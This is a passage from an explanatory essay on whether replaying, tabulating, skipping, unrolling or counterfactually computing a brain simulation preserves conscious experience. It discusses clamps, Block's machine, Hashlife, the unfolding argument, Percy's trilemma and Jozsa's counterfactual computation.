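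The model brain has five identical neurons, *a* to *e*, arranged in a ring. Each receives signals from the three before it, so *a*, *b* and *c* all send signals to *d*. The neurons follow standard equations for how a nerve cell's voltage changes, and they stay silent unless something stimulates them. To prevent runaway firing, each connection drops to half its strength after a spike and recovers over about a second. Two input nodes, one driving *a* and the other driving *b*, represent the part of the brain that passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only the node for *b*, and blue light only the node for *a*. In either case a single neuron fires, which isn't enough to set off the rest.

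Gidon and colleagues showed the model a green light and recorded the voltage of all five neurons at every time step. They then considered two ways of playing it back. A *feedforward* replay ignores what a neuron is doing and writes the recorded voltage over it. A *feedback* replay uses a voltage clamp, which measures the neuron's voltage and injects current only to correct a difference from the recording. In its simplest form, the current is

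$$I(t) = k\,[V_{\text{recorded}}(t) - V(t)]$$

where $k$ is a large constant. The correction is so fast that the neuron never gets noticeably off course.

| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | *b* only | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* and *b* |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* |
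| Green | On | All five | None |

With no light, the clamp supplied the same current that the input nodes had supplied under green light. With red light, *b* was already receiving its normal input, so the clamp supplied only the current that *a* was missing. With green light, the voltage never differed from the recording, so the clamp supplied no current and the neurons drove one another just as they would have without it. But the clamp would have made all five neurons fire whatever the light, so the model's response no longer differed between green and red.

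Gidon and colleagues call the clamp in this condition a "counterfactual eraser". When the clamp is off, the neurons could have fired differently, but turning it on removes that possibility even if it has no corrections to make. Gidon and colleagues argue that if the experience of green depends on computing the color, then turning on the clamp changes or ends the experience while doing nothing to the brain. They take this as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation.

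They contrast the clamp with a pair of glasses that turns everything green. Anyone wearing them also has the same brain activity whatever she looks at, but the glasses don't change how her cortex would respond to other signals. So a computationalist has to say that the clamp affects her experience of green and the glasses don't, though her brain does the same thing in both cases. Chalmers made the same distinction when he said that Bishop's robot with the damaged camera link was only blind.

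#### What the simulation shows

Gidon and colleagues treat the color computation as a placeholder and invite readers to substitute one they think is conscious, so nobody needs to believe that five simulated neurons see green. The simulation shows that a device can remove every alternative to the neurons' activity without changing the activity itself. This already follows from the equation, since there is no current when the two voltages are equal, but the simulation adds a definite case in which we can check what every part does. We can't learn from it whether an experience would change and, as with anesthesia, we couldn't learn that from a human subject's reports either.

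The special case also requires the second run to repeat the first exactly. The model's input nodes send random series of spikes, so the clamp stays idle only if the second series matches the first. This is easy to arrange on a computer. In a living brain, molecular noise makes each neuron behave slightly differently every time, and Gidon and colleagues say that the clamp would have to cancel the new noise and restore the old. So in practice the clamp would always be active. A brain could match its recording by luck, as Marchal's cosmic rays matched Alice's broken circuits. That possibility is enough for a thought experiment, but the laboratory technique wouldn't produce such a match.

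#### Whether the clamp changes the computation

A computationalist can deny that the clamp changes the brain's computation, on the grounds that it is a separate device on standby, like a hidden bomb that would go off if someone did anything unexpected. Gidon and colleagues reply by translating the experiment into a Turing machine. A feedforward replay bypasses the machine's table of rules, while a feedback replay lets the machine use the table and intervenes only if the machine departs from the recording. Either way, the machine can't reach the states that other inputs would have led to, so Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the rules.

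This shows only that the brain and clamp together no longer perform the original computation. The brain itself may still be performing it, because the neurons keep the makeup and connections that would have let them respond differently, as we could verify by unplugging the clamp. If that ability is what matters, the experience stays. This answer doesn't work against Bishop, because he deletes steps from the robot's own program, which leaves nothing to unplug.

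Gidon and colleagues similarly suggest that experience may depend on the brain's "natural counterfactuals", the possibilities built into its composition and structure, which nobody can erase without physically altering the brain. But the clamp stops a neuron from staying silent just as effectively as it stops the network from computing red. If the neuron keeps its natural possibilities because it hasn't changed inside, the network keeps its computational ones for the same reason. The paradox comes from counting the clamp as part of the system in one case and not in the other.

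#### Whether it changes cause and effect

The claim that the clamp leaves cause and effect intact depends on what causation is. Gidon and colleagues say they mean causation in the mechanistic sense, in which one neuron causes another to fire if its signal arrives and sets off the firing. On a simple counterfactual account, *a* causes *c* to fire only if *c* wouldn't have fired without it. By that standard, the clamp disturbs the causal links even when it injects no current, because *c* would have fired anyway.

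But the simple account has a well-known problem with backups. If an assassin shoots someone dead while a second assassin waits in case he misses, the first still caused the death, even though the victim would have died anyway. An idle clamp is this kind of backup, so Gidon and colleagues are probably right that the neurons go on causing one another to fire. Someone who thinks that experience depends on actual causes can say that it survives when the clamp is idle and ends when a feedforward replay takes over. With red light, the clamp produces part of the activity, and they would have to decide whether the experience of green is partly present.

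Harry Frankfurt used a similar device in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility. In his example, Jones decides to do something wrong and does it, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him do it if he had changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Gidon and colleagues replace the device with their eraser and ask whether a computationalist could still blame Jones, given that he might have acted voluntarily without being fully conscious. Frankfurt's case suggests that we judge responsibility by how an act actually came about and ignore an idle backup. This gives some support for treating experience the same way, though responsibility and experience may well depend on different things.

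IIT implies the opposite. It uses a table of the probabilities that a system will go from any given state to any other. With the clamp on, the neurons follow the recording whatever state they start in, so these probabilities no longer depend on the starting state. Gidon and colleagues therefore expect $\Phi$, the theory's measure of how integrated a system is, to fall dramatically. They argue that the clamp isn't part of the neural network in IIT's terms, because it reacts much faster than a neuron and to much smaller changes in voltage, but that it still restricts what the network can do. So IIT also implies that an idle device can diminish an experience. Gidon and colleagues don't regard this as a formal problem for IIT, because the theory ties experience to what a system is rather than what it does. A computationalist who makes experience depend on unused responses holds a very similar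 view, and has to explain why the right program would be enough for experience.

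## Steps skipped, looked up or rearranged

In a full replay, every neuron still goes through the same states as before. An engineer can also remove states by storing an answer instead of working it out. Ordinary programs often look up the sine of an angle in a table, for example, and nobody thinks this changes what the rest of the program does. But if an engineer keeps replacing larger and larger calculations with stored answers, a simulated brain ends up as a single enormous table.

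### Tables in place of neurons

Chalmers accepts lookup on the smallest scale, that of a single neuron. He says it doesn't matter how a silicon chip that replaces a neuron gets from inputs to outputs, and he mentions a lookup table as one way to do it.

A complete table for $n$ on-off inputs needs $2^n$ entries, so each extra input doubles its size. Ten inputs need 1,024 entries, and 266 need roughly $10^{80}$, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real neurons have thousands of inputs, so we need a toy brain to see what happens.

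Suppose the toy brain has 1,000 neurons, each of which fires or stays silent in each millisecond. Ten neurons make a group, and ten groups make a region. Each neuron has 10 inputs, and the simulation normally does 100 small calculations to determine whether the neuron fires. A group receives 20 signals from outside and sends out 2, a region receives 20 and sends out 5, and the whole brain receives 20 from the senses and sends 10 to the muscles.

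Signals can also circulate within a group, so that its output depends on what it received earlier. Suppose a group's output depends on the last 5 milliseconds of input, a region's on the last 50, and the brain's on the whole second since the run began. The table for each then needs an entry for every possible input history of that length.

| What each table replaces | $n$ | Entries in a table | What the machine still produces in one second |
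|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 100 million small results |
| The calculation inside a neuron | 10 | 1,024 | 1 million neuron states |
| A group | 20 × 5 = 100 | About $10^{30}$ | 200,000 signals from groups |
| A region | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | About $10^{301}$ | 50,000 signals from regions |
| The whole brain | 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 | About $4 \times 10^{6020}$ | 10,000 signals to the muscles |

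Unlike a recording, each of these machines sends the muscles the right signals whatever the senses deliver, so the system as a whole keeps its counterfactual sensitivity. But the neuron tables remove everything that went on inside the neurons, and the group tables remove most of the neurons' own states. In the last machine, the only step between the senses and the muscles is finding an entry.

### Block's machine

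Ned Block described a machine like the last one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and sends the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine could reply sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge typed, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

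The list would be impossibly long. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per character. A judge who types 10,000 characters in an hour, or about 28 words a minute, could then type any of about $2^{10{,}000}$ sensible texts, which is more than $10^{3010}$. When we imagine the machine, we probably picture a clerk leafing through a thick book, and nothing like the full list has ever existed, so it is hard to know how far to trust our reaction to the machine.

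Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to behave intelligently. His example also works against the view that the right inputs and outputs are enough for experience, but not against computationalism in general. A computationalist who thinks the method matters can agree with Block, because searching a list is a different method from whatever people do when they talk.

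### Where the experience would go

If the neuron tables preserve an experience and the whole-brain table doesn't, the experience must end or fade somewhere in between. Chalmers's condition for implementation gives a reason, since it requires as many separate parts as the original computation has, and merging ten neurons into one table turns ten parts into one.

But Chalmers's fading qualia argument now causes trouble for him. A subject whose regions are all tables would talk normally about the bright red uniforms and react normally to anything else. If her experience has faded, she seems to be wrong about what she feels, like Joe, even though she behaves normally. Chalmers could reply, as he did to Bishop, that she has lost her beliefs along with her experience. That was easier to accept for Bishop's robot, which could do only one thing, than for someone who can answer any question. To deny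 that she has beliefs, Chalmers would have to say that belief depends on how a system works inside as well as on what it can do. Block says something similar about intelligence, so the position is respectable, but the fading qualia argument doesn't support it.

Another answer is that the experience happened earlier, when someone filled in the table. The obvious way to find out how a brain would respond to an input is to simulate it, and reading the entry afterward just retrieves the result. On this view, building a whole-brain table for one pleasant second is monstrous, because the builder runs the simulation about $4 \times 10^{6020}$ times and so produces every agony that the senses could cause.

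A version from an online discussion removes the earlier run that filled in the table. Suppose astronomers found a huge natural table in space that happened to list a man's responses to torture, though nobody had ever computed them, and someone pointed a telescope at the right entry. Anyone who thinks the experience occurs when the table is filled in should say that the man never suffered. That is consistent, and it seems more plausible than saying that he suffers whenever somebody looks through the telescope.

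We also can't say that lookups never contribute to experience. A logic gate with two on-off inputs does the same job as a table with four entries, and field-programmable gate arrays, a common type of chip, do most of their logic with small lookup tables. At this size, there is no real difference between looking up an answer and working it out. So what matters is how much of the original activity one lookup replaces, not whether a machine uses tables.

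### Jumping ahead in the Game of Life

Hashlife, an algorithm for running Conway's Game of Life, fills its table as it runs, whereas the toy brain's tables were full from the start. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a blog post, discusses what Hashlife would mean for conscious beings in a Life grid, an example the author credits to Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

In Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbors, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per step. Take a square of 8 by 8 cells. The 4 by 4 square at its center is two cells from the edge, so nothing outside the larger square can reach it in two steps. The contents of the larger square therefore fix what the center will look like two steps later. More generally,

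$$\text{a square of side } 2^k \text{ fixes its central square of side } 2^{k-1} \text{ for the next } 2^{k-2} \text{ steps.}$$

With a side of 1,024, Hashlife can advance the central 512 by 512 square by 256 steps at once.

The first time Hashlife processes a pattern, it works out the future state of its center from the stored results for smaller squares, and saves the answer. If the same pattern turns up again, anywhere in the grid and at any later time, Hashlife looks up the answer and skips the steps. It starts slowly, but the jumps get longer as the store fills. Different parts of the grid also run at different rates, so two cells $n$ cells apart can be up to $n$ steps apart in time. Hashlife never builds a full table of possible patterns, which for 8 by 8 squares alone would have $2^{64}$ entries, or about 18 billion billion.

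The post argues that beings in the grid couldn't feel the difference, because the rules of their universe haven't changed. This is right about anything they could notice or report. The author then argues that if a universe provably runs down to a known final state, we could skip from its first state directly to its last. The author thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree, so either Hashlife doesn't support experiences or nobody needs to run the simulation. The author prefers a radical explanation, that every universe mathematics can describe already exists. Running a simulation would then let us see into a world but add nothing to the lives in it. This is close to Durham's conclusion about his dust.

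Skipping steps with Hashlife differs from proving how a universe ends. When Hashlife skips 256 steps, it reuses a result it computed earlier from an identical pattern, so those steps, or something equivalent to them, have already taken place. A proof that a universe ends in darkness needn't include anything about what its inhabitants did beforehand.

One of the post's readers objects that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict the eventual fate of every pattern in it. This doesn't prove that there is no shortcut for predicting a pattern that contains a mind, but a shortcut that avoided anything like the mind's own processing would be surprising.

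A harder case is a simulated mind that goes through exactly the same pattern twice. The second time, Hashlife skips the intermediate steps. Whether this matters depends on how long the jump is compared with the events that make up the experience. A Life pattern that acts as a neuron would need a huge number of cells and steps, so a jump of 256 steps might skip only details within one neuron's response. All the neurons' states would still occur, as they do with the neuron tables. A jump long enough to cover a whole thought is more like looking up an entry in a region's table.

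### How large a time step can be

Aguirre's djinn could compute as many or as few timesteps as it liked. Most simulations need a minimum number of steps to be accurate. Suppose a neuron's voltage $V$ decays according to $dV/dt = -V/\tau$, where $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds. A simple simulation multiplies the voltage by $1 - \Delta t/\tau$ at each step of length $\Delta t$. After 20 milliseconds, the true voltage is 37% of its starting value. The simulated voltage is 36% with steps of 1 millisecond, 25% with steps of 10 milliseconds, and zero with a single step of 20 milliseconds.

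But this equation also has an exact solution, $V(t) = V(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$, which gives the right voltage at any time in one calculation. The djinn's rewriting did the same for the man's entire quantum state. So we can't use accuracy to determine how many steps an experience needs, because one step is accurate with the right formula.

A computationalist should look at what produces each state instead. In a step-by-step simulation, the state at 10 milliseconds produces the state at 20, and larger steps leave out some of these transitions. The djinn gets every state directly from its rewritten starting point. If it computes only every tenth state, the nine it leaves out wouldn't have affected the tenth. So it seems wrong to say the man suffers a tenth as much. Either the rewriting involved something organized like his suffering, or computing more of the states wouldn't have made him suffer.

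### Steps that happen and are then undone

*Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* also describes Time Warp, a technique for simulations that many processors share. Normally the processors have to keep pace with each other, because events in one part of the simulated world may affect the part next to it. Time Warp lets a processor run ahead on the assumption that no message about such events will arrive. If a message arrives late, the processor restores its state from the moment the message should have arrived and runs forward again. The final result is the same as if the processors had kept pace.

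A simulated woman might break her leg just before a rollback and break it again afterward. She might even die and be alive again after the rollback. She remembers at most one broken leg, because the rollback also returned her memory to its earlier state.

Computationalists can't easily dismiss the discarded run. As it ran, each state led to the next in the normal way, and the machine would have responded correctly to other inputs. Erasing the result later doesn't change what happened, just as a drug that erases the memory of an operation doesn't mean the operation was painless. If the run that was kept was painful, the discarded one probably was too, so a simulation could contain pain that doesn't appear in its final history.

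### A network without loops

An engineer can also keep every step but change the wiring. *The Unfolding Argument* uses this possibility against theories that tie experience to loops, in which a signal can return to where it started. In recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. In IIT, a network without loops, called a feedforward network, has $\Phi = 0$ and no experience.

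Any network with loops has a feedforward counterpart that does the same thing for a limited time. Let $h_t$ be the state of the whole network after step $t$, $x_t$ its input at that step, and $F$ the rule that gives its next state. Then

$$h_1 = F(x_1, h_0)$$

$$h_2 = F(x_2, h_1) = F(x_2, F(x_1, h_0))$$

$$h_3 = F(x_3, h_2) = F(x_3, F(x_2, F(x_1, h_0)))$$

The original network uses the same hardware for $F$ each time and feeds the result back in. To unroll it, we build three copies and connect each to the next. For example, let $F$ be a single XOR gate that combines the input with its own previous output, starting from 0. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, its outputs are 1, 1 and 0. Three XOR gates in a row give the same outputs, and no signal returns to a gate it has already passed through.

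An 80-year life lasts about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ milliseconds, so unrolling a brain of 86 billion neurons over a lifetime, with one copy per millisecond, would take about $2 \times 10^{23}$ neurons. Nobody will ever build this, but that number is tiny compared with the number of entries in the toy brain's table. Unrolling multiplies the hardware by the number of steps, while a table's size doubles with every extra bit of input.

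#### The dilemma

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, make a more general claim. They cite theorems showing that networks with and without loops can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there are feedforward networks with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
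3. Apart from measurements of their internal workings, no experiment can tell two such networks apart.
4. We can't assume in advance that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what we're trying to find out.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories on which consciousness requires feedback loops are either false or unscientific. Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of your brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant, which has no loops but sends the same signals to the rest of your brain. You'd still say that you enjoy the sound of rain. If you do hear it, loops aren't necessary and the theories are false. If a defender of the theories says that you don't, no experiment could support that claim.

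They also show how to raise $\Phi$ without changing what a network does. Cut a feedforward network in two, insert a loop-filled device that scrambles the signals, and add a feedforward network that unscrambles them. If $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$ are the functions of the two halves and $g$ is the scrambler's, then

$$f_\beta \circ g^{-1} \circ g \circ f_\alpha = f_\beta \circ f_\alpha$$

The network gives the same answers as before, but we can now make $\Phi$ as high as we like. With a different device, IIT would imply that a system that reports seeing a cat is actually smelling ham.

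Doerig and colleagues admit that loops may still be a good sign of consciousness in humans. A network with loops usually needs far fewer neurons than a loop-free network that does the same computation, and space in the skull is limited. They think this explains why practical approximations of $\Phi$ are higher in people who are awake than in people in a coma.

#### How far the argument reaches

IIT's defenders accept the premise about equivalent networks. Campero and colleagues point out that IIT implies an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. IIT's defenders accept this result and don't consider it a problem for the theory. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun replied in 2020 that the argument assumes a kind of functionalism or behaviorism. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument*.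 The difficulty with relying on first-person experience is that other scientists learn about yours only through what you say and do, which the implant leaves unchanged.

A defender of IIT can still say that we test theories where we can and then apply them where we can't, as physicists do for the inside of black holes. If IIT had made many surprising predictions about human experience that all came true, we would have some reason to believe its conclusions about feedforward systems. But human brains have both feedback loops and the functions those loops carry out, so the same successes might support a theory based on the functions.

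This problem also affects rival theories, which Doerig and colleagues are too quick to exempt. They say that global workspace theory escapes because a feedforward network can also broadcast information. In their model, each layer of the workspace copies its contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any layer. But Block's machine could produce the same reports with no broadcasting. The workspace theorist then has to say either that the machine is conscious, so broadcasting isn't necessary, or that it isn't conscious, which no report could confirm. The same dilemma arises for any theory on which consciousness depends on more than inputs and outputs. Kleiner and Hoel argue in *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021) that it affects a wide range of theories.

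So the argument either rules out nearly every theory of consciousness or has a faulty premise. The fourth premise is the most doubtful. We shouldn't begin by assuming that a measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, but we could come to accept one after it had proved accurate in people whose reports we trust.

An exactly unrolled network goes through every state of the original, and each state still produces the next. The feedforward networks that the theorems provide only approximate the same function. They may have no counterpart to those states, and could be closer to a lookup table. Someone who thinks experience depends on how a function is computed could say that the unrolled network is conscious and the approximating one isn't.

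The 2025 preprint *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* examines a complication from plasticity, the way connections change with use. In a network with loops, strengthening a connection affects every later step, because the network reuses that connection. In the unrolled network, each step has its own copy of the connection, so strengthening one copy doesn't strengthen the next. We can avoid this problem by including the connection strengths in the state $h_t$, so that each layer passes them on. But the layers then need extra machinery to apply the strengths they receive, so copying the original wiring isn't enough.

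### Four answers about grain

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement about consciousness in machines is about which level of description experience depends on. It divides Marr's lowest level into three, which gives five levels: behavior, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. A coarser description supervenes on a finer one, so fixing the algorithm also fixes the inputs and outputs. A change that preserves everything at one level therefore also preserves experience on any view that relies only on coarser levels.

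The choice of level can greatly affect the result. In Chandaria and colleagues' examples for current language models, the probability that the model is conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They say this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, including which level matters, and isn't an estimate of the true probability.

Four answers cover most of the dispute over skipped and rearranged steps.

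| What fixes the experience | Tables in neurons | One table for the whole brain | A Hashlife jump | Exact unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Organization at the level of neurons | Stays | Ends | Stays if the jump skips only details inside neurons | Stays if a part's role can move to new hardware |
| The algorithm | Stays if the work inside neurons isn't part of it | Ends | Stays if the skipped steps aren't part of it | Probably stays |
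| The physical mechanism, as in IIT | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware | Ends |

#### Inputs and outputs

If only inputs and outputs matter, the right level of description is behavior, which we can observe. Doerig and colleagues lean this way when they say we must describe consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it". The drawback is that Block's machine would then be conscious.

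It is also unclear which system's inputs and outputs count. We could draw the boundary around the person, the brain, the visual cortex or a single neuron. A lookup table that replaces the whole brain preserves the person's outputs but not those of the visual cortex, which no longer exists. If we draw a boundary around every neuron, we get something very like Chalmers's view. So this answer leaves the question of grain open until someone justifies a boundary.

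#### Organization that fixes behavior

Chalmers says two systems have the same experience if they share their functional organization at a level fine enough to determine what they can do. He usually takes this to be the level of neurons, but he allows that a coarser level might be enough or a finer one might be necessary. He gives the example of treating each brain hemisphere as one part with a few states, which is too coarse because many simple systems would fit that description without behaving like a person.

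But we can also describe a hemisphere as one part with an astronomically large number of states. Two such parts would determine everything a person can do, and so would a single part with enough states. The single-part description fits both the brain and the whole-brain table. If every description that determines behavior is fine-grained enough, the table has the brain's experiences. Chalmers would need a reason other than behavior to require many parts, and it isn't obvious why those parts should be neurons.

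#### The algorithm

On the third view, the method sets the level. This fits the idea that Block's machine lacks a mind because it produces its outputs by the wrong method. The trouble is that infinitely many algorithms produce the same outputs, because we can always add a step that a later step cancels, such as adding one and then subtracting one (Percy 2024, *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*).

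Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, remove pointless steps like these automatically. If removing them counts as changing the algorithm, the compiler could change what a simulated person feels. If it doesn't, we need a rule for which steps are pointless. The rule can't be that a step is pointless whenever removing it leaves the output the same, because then every step Block's machine leaves out would be pointless.

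Another problem is that the brain may not have an algorithm separate from its biology. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that it probably doesn't. Computers separate software from hardware so that they can run new programs, but brains don't download programs, and the separation would use extra energy. Neuron firing also depends on fine biological details, such as the paths of individual neurotransmitters.

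This last point is weaker than it looks, because a detail can affect what a brain does without being part of its method. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, for example, but it isn't part of the program. We know what a computer's program is because somebody wrote it. For the brain, we have to decide which details are part of the method and which are interference, since the biology doesn't mark them as one or the other.

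#### The physical mechanism

The last answer avoids this decision by appealing to the physical system itself. But the atoms in your brain change constantly while you keep having the same kinds of experience, so even this view has to ignore some physical differences. IIT's rule for this is that, among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest $\Phi$ is conscious.

This is an advantage, because the theory determines the level and no observer has to choose it. However, somebody still had to choose the measure. Doerig and colleagues point out that IIT's basic principles don't determine a single definition of $\Phi$, and that different practical measures give very different results. Accepting this answer also means giving up computationalism.

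### Percy's trilemma

Percy, who helped formulate the slicing problem, thinks there is a more fundamental difficulty than the choice of level. We have to make three decisions before we can say which algorithm a physical system carries out, and he thinks physics settles none of them.

We first have to separate the system from its surroundings. Suppose a laptop displays a math problem, and a robot reads the screen, solves the problem and speaks the answer to a blind user. For the user, the laptop and the robot together are one calculator, even though the laptop seems to end at its screen.

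Then we have to choose which inputs and outputs to consider. The hour hand of a grandfather clock divides half a day into 12 equal parts. The moments when its two hands overlap divide the same half day into 11, so the clock could remind you to take 11 evenly spaced pills. Percy also describes a circuit with two inputs and two outputs:

| Inputs set to 1 | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
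| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

If we read only the first output, the circuit computes XOR. If we read only the second, it computes AND. If we read both, it adds two one-digit binary numbers.

Finally, we have to assign meanings to the signals. The digits 100 stand for one hundred in decimal and four in binary, and nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct.

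For an ordinary computer, the user can make all three decisions. That won't do for consciousness, since whether you are in pain can't depend on how somebody else chooses to describe you. Percy argues that any computational theory that tries to do without an observer will have to weaken at least one of three attractive features:

- *Causal relevance*: the computation behind an experience makes a difference to what happens, which could explain why evolution favored it.
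- *Substrate neutrality*: the material doesn't matter.
- *Assignment discrimination*: some things are conscious and most aren't.

If the boundary is a physical one, such as the edge of an electromagnetic field, a computer without such a field couldn't have the experience, so the material matters after all. If a system performs every algorithm we could read into it, consciousness may be almost everywhere. IIT picks out the system with the highest $\Phi$, but Percy objects that having the highest $\Phi$ has no effects of its own, and that the theory still attributes a little consciousness to very simple systems, such as XOR gates.

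The decision about meaning is the least worrying of the three. A computationalist can say that experience depends on how the signals affect each other, not on what they stand for. The decision about outputs is also manageable, because the circuit computes all three functions and Chalmers already accepts that one object can carry out many computations. If the algorithm for an experience is complex enough, very few objects will carry it out. Percy agrees that this is possible, but he objects that nobody has specified such an algorithm, and that the features theorists mention, such as broadcasting to several modules, are easy to find in simple machines.

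The boundary of the conscious system is harder to settle. Percy considers a person together with a river she is touching. This larger system contains everything that makes her conscious, so it seems to meet the same condition, as do countless others that contain her. A natural reply is that the larger system *has* a conscious part without being a second conscious thing, just as a house with a piano in it isn't a second piano. Percy considers a strict version of this reply, on which only the part that exactly matches the algorithm is conscious. He thinks it is risky, because brains differ from one another and change over time, so some additions must leave a system conscious. That shows the boundary is vague, but it may still exclude the river.

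Percy calls for theorists to name specific algorithms and then look for them in actual physical systems, rather than concluding, as some critics do, that computationalism is impossible. If theorists must give up an assumption, he suggests the assumption that consciousness is rare, since our intuitions about consciousness evolved to deal with people and animals. But giving it up wouldn't tell us what happens to the simulated brain's experience as lookup tables replace its parts. Even if nearly everything has some experience, a pain might still turn into something quite different during the replacement.

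## A quantum computer that answers without running

Even a lookup table normally depends on an earlier run of the computation to fill it in. Quantum mechanics seems to allow an answer without the computation ever running, through a method that started as a way of testing bombs.

### Testing a bomb without setting it off

In *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements*, Elitzur and Vaidman (1993) imagine bombs so sensitive that a single photon, the smallest unit of light, sets them off. Some are duds, whose sensors let photons pass straight through. Shining a light on a bomb would show whether it works, but a working bomb would explode.

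Their solution uses an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and then recombines it. A half-silvered mirror does the splitting, and a second one recombines the paths and sends the photon to one of two detectors, $D_1$ and $D_2$. Quantum theory gives each path an *amplitude*, a number whose square is the probability of finding the photon there. Each path has an amplitude of $1/\sqrt2$ and so a probability of one half. Amplitudes can be negative, which means that the contributions from two paths can cancel. With both paths open, the amplitudes at the detectors are

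$$D_1:\ \tfrac12+\tfrac12=1, \qquad D_2:\ \tfrac12-\tfrac12=0,$$

so every photon goes to $D_1$.

A bomb on one of the paths changes nothing if it is a dud. A live bomb explodes if the photon is on its path, which has a probability of one half. If it doesn't explode, only the other path contributes, with an amplitude of $\tfrac12$ at each detector, so there is no cancellation at either detector.

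| What happens | Live bomb | Dud |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb explodes | 1/2 | 0 |
| $D_2$ clicks, so the bomb is live and intact | 1/4 | 0 |
| $D_1$ clicks, which tells us nothing | 1/4 | 1 |

If we send another photon after each click at $D_1$, the total chance of finding a live bomb intact is $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac13$. With mirrors that split the light unequally, the chance rises to about one half.

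The bomb affects the result by removing a contribution that would have stopped $D_2$ from clicking. This resembles the double prevention in Maudlin's machine, where water in a trough kept a float from dropping. Vaidman acknowledges in *The Meaning of the Interaction-Free Measurements* (2001) that the term "interaction-free" is disputed. But the method finds working bombs without blowing them up, and physicists have since extended it to imaging and communication (*Diffraction-Based Interaction-Free Measurements*, 2019).

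### A computer in place of the bomb

In *Quantum Effects in Algorithms*, Jozsa (1998) replaces the bomb with a quantum computer that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain number is prime. The computer has a switch that can be in a *superposition* of off and on, meaning both states have an amplitude, just as both paths did. The output register starts at 0, and a run changes it to 1 if the answer is yes. Everything else in the computer must return to its initial state by the end of the run.

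A run therefore leaves a mark only if it gives 1, so an answer of 1 corresponds to a live bomb and an answer of 0 to a dud. In the simplest version, if the answer is 1, we have a one in four chance of learning this while the register still shows 0. We then know that the computer hasn't run, because a run would have changed the register.

The chance improves if we give the computer many weak opportunities to run:

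1. Turn the switch from off toward on by a small angle, $\pi/2N$.
2. Wait for as long as a run would take.
3. Look at the output register. If it shows 1, the computer has run and the attempt has failed.
4. Otherwise, repeat until there have been $N$ passes, and then look at the switch.

If the answer is 1, finding a 0 in the register puts the switch fully back to off, so it never gets any further than the first small turn. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno or watched-pot effect. If the answer is 0, looking at the register reveals nothing about the switch, and the small turns add up until it is fully on. So the final position of the switch gives the answer. When the answer is 1, the probability of getting through every pass without a run is

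$$\left(\cos^2\frac{\pi}{2N}\right)^{N} \approx 1-\frac{\pi^2}{4N}.$$

With 100 passes this is 97.6%, which leaves a 2.4% chance of a run.

The method saves no time, since each pass must last as long as a run. It also doesn't avoid running the computer when the answer is 0. In that case, the part of the state in which the switch is on has a *weight* (the square of its amplitude) of $\sin^2(n\pi/2N)$ in pass $n$, and these weights add up to $(N+1)/2$ over all the passes.

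| Passes | Chance of a run if the answer is 1 | Total weight of the runs if the answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 500.5 |

So each extra pass makes a run less likely for one answer and adds to the running for the other.

### Both answers can't be free

We can protect whichever answer we like by swapping the labels. We can also toss a coin to decide which to protect, so that either answer has a chance of nearly one half of coming without a run. Jozsa left open whether some cleverer method could do better. Mitchison and Jozsa (2000), in *Counterfactual Computation*, proved that none can. If $p_0$ is the probability of learning the answer without a run when it is 0, and $p_1$ the same probability when it is 1, then

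$$p_0+p_1\le 1.$$

They count an answer as free only if the result that reveals it could not have occurred with the other answer, or by any route on which the switch was on. Every free result therefore belongs to the part of the state in which the switch was always off. That part develops the same way whichever answer the computer would have given, because a computer that is off does the same thing in both cases. The results that reveal a free 0 and those that reveal a free 1 are therefore separate portions of the same part, whose total weight can't exceed 1.

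Mitchison and Jozsa also show that getting close to this limit takes an unlimited number of opportunities. With only one opportunity, $p_1$ can't be more than one quarter, which the simplest version already reaches.

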